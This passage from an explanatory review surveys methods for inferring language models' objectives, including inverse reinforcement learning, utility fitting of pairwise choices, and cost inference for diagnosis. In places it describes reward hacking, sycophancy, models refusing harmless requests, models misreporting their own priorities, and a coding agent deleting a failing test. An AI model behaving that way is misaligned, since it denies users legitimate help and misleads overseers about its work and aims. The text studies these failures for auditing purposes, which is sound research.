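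Patel and colleagues measured how well the recovered reward classified examples and how close it was to the training reward. They measured closeness with STARC, a distance that first shifts and rescales the two sets of scores to remove harmless differences in scale and constants. In the form they used, it is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 2. The table below reports classification as AUC, the probability that the reward scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

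| Method, on Pythia-410M | AUC (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin, label-free failures | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, label-free failures | 0.922 | 0.822 |

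The label-free maximum-entropy version is the best classifier, but it is farther from the training reward than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Patel and colleagues write that the label-free version has the smallest distance, which contradicts their table. The versions that come closer to the training reward need toxicity labels, and an auditor who knows to supply those labels already has a good idea of the training reward.

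The guessing game suggests a reason for this result. In the example with two replies, one in five differing pairs ranked the replies wrongly because the trained model sometimes gives the worse reply. The label-free method treats such pairs as failures and adjusts the reward to fit them better. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may treat ambiguity in the preferences as an error.

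They also prove that the method reduces the number of possible rewards, because fewer rewards meet stricter demands. This is true of any added demand, even a mistaken one, so the proof does not show that the training reward is among those that remain.

In other respects the method improved on ordinary IRL. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, the label-free version was right on 1,001 that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL got wrong, and wrong on 457 that ordinary IRL got right. When Patel and colleagues retrained a 360M model on various rewards, toxicity fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard one and 4% with the true one. All the methods did worse when few pairs contained a toxic reply followed by a non-toxic one, and the failure-aware ones sometimes did worst.

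### A range of rewards instead of one

*The Alignment Auditor* uses Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over reward functions instead of a single best fit. It represents each reply as the average of a language model's internal activations and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. It starts with a normal prior on the weights, centred on zero, and updates it with the Bradley–Terry rule on pairs of replies from before and after RLHF. This gives a mean and variance for each weight, and therefore a range of plausible rewards for each reply.

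The researchers split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. They applied the method to models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, again trained against a toxicity classifier. On the 8B Llama model, the inferred reward correctly identified the trained model's reply in 77% of pairs and separated toxic from non-toxic texts with an AUC of 0.92. On a second task, which rewarded helpfulness, the figures were 73% and 0.70. Helpfulness is harder to infer from a reply than toxicity, and using an 8B model instead of a 1B model hardly improved the result.

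The paper's main evidence that ambiguity fell is that the distribution over weights shrank in every round, as measured by its log-determinant (the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances). For the 1B Llama model, the log-determinant was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds, a difference the paper calls dramatic.

However, this kind of model shrinks whatever the data contain. When the fit has converged, the new variance of a weight satisfies

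1/new variance = 1/old variance + Σ α²d²·E[q(1 − q)]

The sum runs over the pairs in the round. Here d is the difference between the two replies on that feature, α is a fixed scale, and q is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed order, averaged over the plausible weights. None of the added terms can be negative, so the variance cannot rise. If α is 1, the old variance is 1, and a single pair differs by 2 on the feature, with q close to 0.5, the pair adds about 1 and the variance roughly halves. This would happen even if a coin toss had decided which reply was labelled as preferred. Shrinkage therefore shows that the method has processed more data, and would occur even if the weighted-sum assumption were badly wrong.

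The hidden state of the 1B Llama model has 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, a fall of 701 in the log-determinant means that the standard deviation of a typical weight was only about 16% lower. Accuracy on pairs did not improve (76% with one round and 75% with five), but the AUC for single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

The method also flags replies for which the inferred reward is uncertain. In one test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and used the variance of the inferred reward to detect the affected completions. This gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average inferred reward and about 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a reply's features lie from those in the training data.

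Most of that correlation probably follows from the form of the model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance is

variance of the reward = Σ (variance of weight j) × (feature j)²

The researchers standardised the features, so each has an average of zero and the same spread. If the features were also uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be the sum of the squared features. The variance of the inferred reward would then be exactly proportional to this sum whenever all the weights had equal variance. Both the variance and the distance measure how unusual a reply is. Flagging unusual replies is useful, but an observer could do it with the distance alone, without inferring any reward, and the keyword test did not compare against the distance. A more informative test would check whether the inferred reward disagrees with the true one more often on replies where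 the inferred reward has high variance.

The retraining experiment is more convincing. The researchers retrained the baseline model using the average inferred reward from each round. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The reward from round one led to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Training became unstable, and the final model was more toxic than the others. The additional data evidently corrected an important error in the reward, but pairwise accuracy would barely have shown this, since it differed little between the single-round and five-round fits.

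### Searching a recovered reward for reward hacking

Reward hacking can also happen in the original RLHF, and then the recovered reward might show what the model learned to exploit. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) aim to find this out in *IR3*, using a larger version of the guessing game. A network with 98 million parameters takes five replies to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the baseline, and gives each a score R. The softmax rule, with a temperature of 1, turns the scores into a probability that each reply came from the trained model. The *contrastive loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the trained model's reply. Beigi and colleagues prove that the baseline probabilities cancel out, so the method needs only samples of text. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores converge to the log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt.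 They therefore estimate the reward divided by β, although β is missing from one of the paper's equations.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they trained on five published reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in its table 0.89 is the maximum.) The recovered and true rewards agreed on which of two replies was better in 84% to 88% of cases. The weakest result was for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, then stopped improving.

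They also trained the baseline again on the recovered reward and compared the result with the original RLHF model. They tested two simpler ways of copying a model as well, imitating its replies and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward. GPT-4 judged which model's replies were better.

| Model | KL distance from the RLHF model | Average true reward | Wins against the RLHF model |
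|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.0240 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.0180 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The model trained on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the RLHF model's gain in true reward, but it closed only about half of the KL distance to that model, so its text was still noticeably different. Some of the remaining distance may be due to chance, since two training runs on the same reward rarely produce identical models. Training another model on the true reward and comparing it with the RLHF model would show how much distance chance alone produces.

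Beigi and colleagues break the recovered reward into parts to see what it responds to. The network's last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of internal activations. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set, turns this into a sum of contributions from individual features. The researchers then take some known examples of reward hacking and flag any feature whose average contribution to the reward in those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

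In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described the text that activated each one, and the descriptions fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, the 19 flagged features involved stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety.

The total contribution of the flagged features could also be used to detect hacked replies, with an AUC of 0.88 for overlong answers, 0.86 for excessive refusals and 0.91 in an artificial test where a model had over-optimised an imperfect reward. A simple rule based on length reached 0.79 for overlong answers, so the more complex method added less there than elsewhere. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while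 refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This suggests that the features had a real connection with the unwanted refusals.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking in question, so somebody must already have noticed the problem and collected cases of it. Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds the patterns without being told what to look for, but the examples supply much of that information. They acknowledge that the need for examples limits the method's use against hacking that nobody has anticipated.

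### Side effects, style and shared habits

The best strategy in the guessing game uses every difference between the two models, whether or not it is related to the training reward. Suppose the trained model opens 60% of its replies with "Certainly" and the baseline opens 10% that way. By the log-ratio formula, opening with that word adds β[log(0.6/0.1) − log(0.4/0.9)], or 2.6β, to the inferred reward, almost twice the 1.39β for being polite in the earlier example. A perfect contrastive fit would recover both differences and make the opening word look more important than politeness.

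If the log-ratio relation held exactly, this would be correct, because only the reward could have made the word more common. Real training also changes habits that don't affect the reward. For example, in a small demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues, a model completed sentences with adjectives. The training reward was 0.5 for any non-toxic adjective on a list and −0.5 for any toxic one, plus a little random noise. In 500 completions before training, the model used non-toxic adjectives 217 times and chose 50 different ones. After training, it used them 499 times but chose only 31 different ones. Apart from the noise, all the non-toxic adjectives earned the same reward, yet a perfect fit to the outputs would assign a higher reward to the ones the model kept using than to the ones it dropped.

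A restricted reward function, such as the weighted sum in *The Alignment Auditor*, cannot represent every difference, but it does not reliably leave out the accidental ones. The available features may express an accidental habit, such as writing longer replies, more easily than a rewarded quality, such as accuracy.

The opposite problem arises with habits that both models share. If the baseline already flatters users and RLHF leaves the relative probabilities of flattering and frank replies unchanged, the log ratio for flattery is zero. The inferred reward will then give flattery no value, even though the trained model flatters users all the time. Comparing a model with its baseline can at best recover the reward from the last stage of training, not the tendencies from earlier stages, which may affect the model's behaviour just as much.

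All four groups of researchers chose the training rewards themselves, so they could check their answers. None of their models had more than about 8 billion parameters. An outside observer of a commercial model usually knows neither the reward nor the baseline. The observer could substitute another model for the baseline, but every difference between the substitute and the real baseline would then become part of the inferred reward.

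## What do a model's choices between options reveal about its objectives?

A model's choices between fixed options reveal how it ranks them, and for large models a single set of scores predicts most of the choices. The choices reveal much less about how strongly the model prefers one option to another, because the order of the options, the wording and the lack of a neutral answer can all affect its answers. When an option has uncertain consequences, an observer also needs to know what the model believes about those consequences to infer its preferences. This approach needs no baseline model, unlike the methods that recover a training reward, so researchers can use it on commercial models that return only text.

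### From choices to scores

A *utility model* gives each outcome a numerical score, fitted so that the language model chooses higher-scored outcomes more often. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the outcome with the higher draw wins. This gives

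P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% at 0, 69% at 0.5, 84% at 1 and 93% at 1.5.

Suppose a language model compares three outcomes: a 10% fall in global poverty, a kayak and ten dollars. It picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, and the kayak over the ten dollars 69% of the time. If the outcomes' utilities are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of ½, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. The choice rates then imply gaps of 1 and 0.5 between the mean utilities. If the ten dollars has a mean utility of 0, the kayak has 0.5 and the fall in poverty has 1.5. These values predict that the model will pick the fall in poverty over the ten dollars 93% of the time, a comparison that wasn't used to fit them.

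If the model chose the alternative to the ten dollars only 60% of the time, no set of scores with equal variances would fit its choices. Unequal variances let the formula match any percentage above 69%, but none below it. If the model usually preferred the ten dollars, its preferences would form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. Three outcomes are a weak test of the formula because so many percentages would fit. Testing it on 500 outcomes is more demanding because they form 124,750 pairs, which the formula must fit with only 1,000 means and variances.

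The unit of these scores is arbitrary, as it was for the taxi driver's rewards.

### The preferences of 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a horse", a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, a rise in interest rates and an asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options. The first pairs were random. An algorithm then chose pairs of outcomes with close scores and few comparisons so far, because comparing these would be most informative.

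The larger models had more coherent preferences. They chose more decisively, and the utility model predicted their choices more accurately on comparisons not used to fit it. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if choices were random. The larger models also gave gambles a value closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results don't establish whether fitted utilities motivate behaviour in other tasks.

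The researchers also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that calculate a number from a model's internal activations, to predict the utilities. In larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices, so the activations contain information about the utilities. To be an internal goal, this information would also have to cause the choices, which a probe cannot establish.

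Some of the fitted utilities were ones that no developer would have intended. To compare the value of lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people N and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

From these curves, the researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but also to futures that reversed their strongest preferences.

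An exchange rate of ten lives to one can come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of lives. If two groups have the same slope a, N lives in the first group are worth one in the second when ln(N) equals the second group's b minus the first's, divided by a. With a slope of 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference in b of 2.3. If the denominator in the Thurstonian formula is 1, the model would then choose one life in the second group over one in the first 99% of the time. With a slope of 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 gives the same rate, and the model would make that choice 68% of the time.

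### Order, wording and the missing neutral answer

Some models often pick "A" regardless of which outcome is labelled "A". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. For example, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Counting "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the utility model more accurate on held-out comparisons.

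These results fit a second explanation equally well. The option labelled A may simply get a bonus that decides the answer when the two outcomes are close in value and makes no difference otherwise. Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat the effect this way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. When they offered GPT-4o two identical investments, it chose the same letter about 99% of the time.

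How the observer should correct the data depends on the explanation. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing a horse over a kayak are 1, which means a 73% preference, but labelling an option "A" adds 4 to its log-odds. The model then picks the horse 99% of the time when it is option A and 5% of the time when it is option B. Mazeika and colleagues average the choices, which here gives 52%. This still ranks the horse first but looks like indifference, and ten answers in each order would rarely distinguish it from 50%. Buchanan and Foster instead take the log-odds of answering "A" in each order, 5 and 3, and halve the difference, which recovers the correct value of 1.

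Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with other phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they gave opinion surveys to five leading models. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

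The two findings are compatible. The surveys used rating scales rather than pairwise choices, and a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even when choices between similar outcomes change. A model may rank an asteroid impact below a kayak in every language and still switch its choice between two similar policies. The broad ranking is therefore more reliable than small differences within it, such as differences in the value placed on lives in different countries.

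The lack of a neutral answer is a more serious problem for the exchange rates. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o express indifference, it valued lives in different countries equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When the models were asked to state their preferences and could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

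A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference, because developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides on such questions. If it is deployed where it must choose, its forced choices may predict its behaviour better than its neutral answers. However, a utility model measures the strength of a preference by its consistency, and a language model can choose consistently for a trivial reason. The forced choices show which way GPT-4o leans when it must choose, but they are poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten people to save one.

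### Small improvements to an option

A sensible chooser who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test this on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a "value ladder" of seven statements. The original is in the middle, three versions weaken the feature that makes it attractive, and three strengthen it. People and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and 100 remained.

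The researchers compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as it improved. A curve passes if it never falls. The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
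| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved coherence at every model size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues, that coherence does not simply emerge as models become more capable.

The test is strict because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way, even by one answer in 20. If the steps failed independently, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that only about 9% of steps went the wrong way. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always rejects the ladder's statement gets full marks without detecting any improvement.

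These results are consistent with a cycle rate below 1%, because three outcomes drawn from a varied list are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. Both experiments suggest that a utility function describes large differences in value well but small ones badly.

### When the model is unsure what will happen

An AI that advises doctors chooses a diagnosis when it is uncertain whether the patient is ill, so its choice depends on both its beliefs and its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues measure the beliefs separately so that they can infer the preferences.

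Researchers show a model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has a particular condition. In a separate conversation, they ask the model to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They then look for the penalties for a *false negative* (missing an illness), a *false positive* (diagnosing a healthy patient as ill) and a deferral that best explain the model's decisions.

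Leave deferral aside for a moment. If p is the probability of illness, a diagnosis of "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. A diagnosis of "healthy" has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal when

cost of a false negative / cost of a false positive = (1 − p) / p

Suppose a model diagnoses illness whenever its stated probability is at least 0.2. If that probability matches its belief, it acts as if missing an illness were 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if it actually believed the probability was 0.4 when it stated 0.2, the ratio is only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The decisions are the same in both cases, so an observer who relied on the stated probability in the second case would greatly overestimate the model's concern about missed illness.

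Allowing the model to defer adds a second threshold. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.4 for deferring, and let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Answering "healthy" has a lower expected penalty than deferring when 4p is below 0.4, or p is below 0.1. Answering "ill" has a lower expected penalty than deferring when 1 − p is below 0.4, or p is above 0.6. The model should defer between these two values. An observer who sees it switch at 0.1 and 0.6 can work out the ratio of the deferral penalty to each error penalty.

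Real decisions don't switch this cleanly, so Yamin and colleagues fit the costs with the softmax rule, using minus the expected cost as the reward. This fit also identifies only the ratios between the costs.

The study tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were optimal given the model's stated probabilities and one of three sets of costs: those fitted to its decisions, those it reported for the task in general, and those it reported for the individual case.

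| Model | Fitted costs | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The fitted costs describe the models' decisions better than the models' own reports do. Every model overstated how much more heavily it weighed false negatives than false positives, so an auditor who only asked a model about its priorities would get a misleading answer.

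The figures for fitted costs are weaker evidence than they seem, because in some settings the models nearly always deferred. Any set of costs that assigns a low enough cost to deferral would then match most decisions, as would the guess that the model always defers. The fit also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own earlier probability to the question, consistency rose to between 85% and 100%. The models also deferred less, so the inferred cost of deferral went up. The inferred objective therefore changed even though the patient and the model's estimate stayed the same.

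Yamin and colleagues checked how much errors in the stated probabilities affected their results. Adding random errors of about 10% to the probabilities moved the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five separate reports of each probability changed the ratios by less than 2%. These checks cover random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not consistent ones, such as a model reporting 0.2 whenever it believes 0.4. The researchers also tested whether the decisions reveal any information about the illness that the stated probabilities lack. A model that always reported half its real belief could pass such a test, because its reports would carry the same information as its beliefs.

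The most demanding test of the fitted costs is whether they predict the effect of new instructions. If a prompt tells a model to treat a false negative as ten times as bad as a false positive, a model that obeys should diagnose illness whenever its probability is at least 1/11, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how much each instruction would reduce the total cost of the decisions, then compared the predictions with the observed results.

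| Instruction | Correlation when the prediction assumes the instruction works exactly as intended | Correlation when the prediction uses costs refitted after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Use these costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Use this correct probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The figure of 0.56 is for a prediction made without using the new decisions, so it shows that the fitted costs contain useful information. The figures of 0.91 and 0.75 are closer to measures of fit, because the refitted costs come from the same decisions they are used to explain. They do support Yamin and colleagues' explanation for the errors. Models often adopted the requested costs only partly, overshot them or moved in the wrong direction. Supplying a correct probability also changed the costs the models appeared to use, which is probably why predictions that held those costs fixed failed. An observer therefore can't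 assume that a prompt about facts will leave a model's apparent preferences unchanged.

### Honesty against kindness

Yamin and colleagues fit a few costs instead of hundreds of separate scores. Murthy and colleagues do something similar with conversation, in the experiment where models choose a remark about a friend's cake. They use a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people, in which the utility of a remark is

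U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

*Informativeness* is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the speaker's true rating. *Kindness* is the number of stars the listener will, on average, think the cake received. *Impression* is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty).

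Suppose a cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" assigns a 90% probability to one star and 10% to two. A listener who hears "not amazing" assigns 30% to one star, 40% to two and 30% to three. Leaving impression aside, if the speaker weights informativeness and kindness equally, at 0.5 each, "terrible" has a utility of about 0.50 and "not amazing" about 0.40, so the speaker says "terrible". If the weights are 0.3 on informativeness and 0.7 on kindness, the utilities are 0.74 for "terrible" and 1.04 for "not amazing", so the speaker switches to "not amazing".

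The fit depends on how the listener will understand each remark. Murthy and colleagues therefore ask each language model separately whether a speaker who gave the cake a certain number of stars thought it was, for instance, amazing.

Among commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, those that reasoned before answering projected more honesty. A small amount of reasoning raised φ by 0.23, and a moderate amount had about the same effect. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, but by more than they shift people's. People's φ was 0.49 when they aimed to be informative and 0.37 when they aimed to be kind.

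Models told to make someone feel good had a low φ and a high weight on impression, but low weights on informativeness and kindness. The fit describes a speaker more concerned with seeming kind than with being kind. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this pattern as a sign of *sycophancy*, pleasing users at the expense of the truth. To show that it can diagnose sycophancy, they would need to find it in models known to be sycophantic without being told to make someone feel good, and they suggest testing models trained to be sycophantic.

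They also followed two smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training and depended more on the starting model than on the feedback data or training method. This supports the earlier concern that comparing a model with its baseline leaves out tendencies it already had.

On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The fitted weights therefore capture a real pattern in the model's choices, but random weights are easy to beat. In one version of the task, the model says what another person would be most likely to say, so a high weight on kindness may describe its view of people rather than its own priorities. The researchers averaged the main results over this version and two others, written in the first and second person. They acknowledge that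 the goals in their formula come from studies of people and may not be the ones that best describe language models.

### Reading preferences from the model's own scores

In most of these experiments, the softmax or Thurstonian rule is an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Buchanan and Foster point out that softmax is exactly how a language model chooses a one-token answer. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a *logit*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With open weights, an observer can read the scores for "A" and "B" directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

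This removes the uncertainty about the form of the noise, but it doesn't mean the scores are preferences, since a model also has logits for the next word after "The color of the sky is". To call the scores utilities, the observer has to show that they depend on what the options are worth and not on how the question presents them.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models, seven with open weights and five commercial, to choose between investments. Each had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They fitted the utility

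V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. The gap between the two logits should equal the gap in V times a scale factor κ.

For example, option A might offer a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and option B a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) had a β of 0.0031 and a κ of 0.311, so the formula predicts that it picks the riskier option B 69% of the time. Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) had a β of 0.0114 and a κ of 0.098, so the formula predicts 34%. All 12 models were risk-averse, and the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps.

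After correcting for the order of the options, every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Preference cycles were rare, with consistency scores between 0.857 and 1. The models did badly when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. If those odds change by a factor f, the score is 2/(1 + f), so a score of 1 means no change. The average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4, and the latter corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds.

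Buchanan and Foster link these failures to the models' bias towards one position in the menu. The scale factor, κ, may also play a part. It ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4. A model with a small κ has small logit gaps everywhere, so the same relative disturbance changes its odds less and gives it a better score. Among the seven open models, scores fall as κ rises, with only one model out of order. The ranking on this test may therefore partly reflect how strongly each model favours some options over others.

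Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on preferences they had trained into a model. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new menus, they recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both lie just outside. The estimates are still close to the targets, off by 13% and about 1%. The test favoured the method, because the training pushed the logits towards the same formula that they then fitted. It shows that the method can recover an objective of the assumed form, but not that a model without this training has preferences of that form.

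The measurements also cover only one-token answers given without reasoning. In the value-ladder experiment, reasoning raised the share of coherent curves by 17 to 33 percentage points, so a model's attitude to risk in a one-token answer may differ from its attitude in a longer one.

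## What can be inferred from the action log of an agent?

An observer can infer from an action log which outcomes an agent's choices favour, but only by also modelling what the agent believed, how far ahead it planned and how reliably it followed its plans. In a small maze, values fitted to some of a language model's moves predicted fewer than half of its other moves. In three short economic games, a richer method recovered the broad priorities researchers had written into the agents' instructions, and parameters fitted in one game helped predict choices in another.

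Logs are harder to interpret than single replies. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and deletes a failing test. Its goal may be to make the tests pass, or to write a better test three steps later, so an observer needs to see the later steps to interpret the deletion. The agent's memory may also contain a note that the test is obsolete, which an observer who has only the commands won't see. If the agent lacks permission to delete the file, the attempt will fail, and a log of file changes won't record it. The deletion also serves several goals at once, because it removes an error message and shortens the test run.

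Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. They study simulated pedestrians, and they separate beliefs from desires by comparing a pedestrian's long-run habits with its recent trips. A pedestrian that used to visit a café and has stopped may still like the café but believe that it is closed. They could train their system to make this inference because they had set the pedestrians' beliefs and desires themselves. Nobody has labels for a language model's beliefs and desires, so an observer needs another source of evidence about its beliefs.

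### Values fitted to moves in a maze

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* looks for that evidence in the model's internal activations. The agent, a language model called gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine text maze. The maze had 39 open squares and 142 possible states, counting whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 trajectories.

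The researchers made the log unusually easy to interpret. Every move had a predictable result. At each step the model saw the whole map and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. The log therefore didn't depend on hidden memory or unreliable tools. At each step the model reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers also made it choose without reasoning, which gave them a second set of actions to compare.

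Their version of maximum-entropy IRL uses one-step lookahead. It gives each state a value and applies the softmax rule with temperature 1 to the values of the states that the four moves lead to.

The value of a state is a weighted sum of the model's own activations, averaged over its visits to that state, so an observer who sees only the moves could not use this method. Each state comes with thousands of activations and there are only 142 states, so a weighted sum could give the states almost any set of values. To limit this, the researchers penalised large weights and tested the fit on decisions from states they had left out of the fitting.

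On these held-out decisions, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the actions chosen before reasoning and 45.2% of those chosen after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Always guessing the most common action would do at least as well as random guessing, and might beat 29.2%, because the actions chosen before reasoning were heavily skewed towards some directions. The researchers warn that this imbalance makes the two percentages hard to compare.

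An obvious alternative explanation is that the model was simply heading for the goal. In a separate analysis of 95 trajectories, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked for a move. The model's preferred move lay on a shortest route in 76.7% of these checks. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent and had the stated goal might therefore have predicted more moves correctly than one using the fitted values. The comparison is rough because the observer would have to guess wherever two routes were equally short.

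The fitted values also differ from rewards because the value of a state includes whatever the agent can expect to gain later. An ordinary corridor square therefore has a high value if it leads to the goal. Suppose only the goal carries a reward, of 1, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by 10%. For an agent that plans ahead, entering the goal is worth 1, entering the square before it 0.9, and entering the one before that 0.81. An agent that considers only the next square would make the same moves if its rewards for entering these squares were exactly those amounts. This is the ambiguity of reward shaping again. An observer could test the two explanations by moving the goal and checking whether the values of the corridor squares change, but the main study used a single layout.

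### Uncertain about the maze, or inconsistent?

To separate uncertainty from inconsistency, the study uses *regret*, the value an agent loses by not taking the best action. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in square A and a 40% chance that it is in square B. Its possible moves have these values:

| Move | In square A | In square B | Average given its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
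| Up | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

If the agent knew which square it was in, it would go up in A and right in B, for an average of 3.6. Without knowing, it would average 2.4 by going up and 1.8 by going right. If it goes right, its expected regret is therefore 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8, which the study splits into two parts. The *value of information* is 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, the amount the agent loses by not knowing its square, even if it takes the better action. The *belief-action gap* is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, the further amount it loses by going right instead of up.

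To estimate the beliefs, the researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, the key and the door from its activations. Before reasoning, the most likely position according to the probe was within one square of the true one in 95.5% of held-out cases. After reasoning, this fell to 60.8%. Combining these beliefs with the fitted values gave the following averages over all decisions:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
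|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
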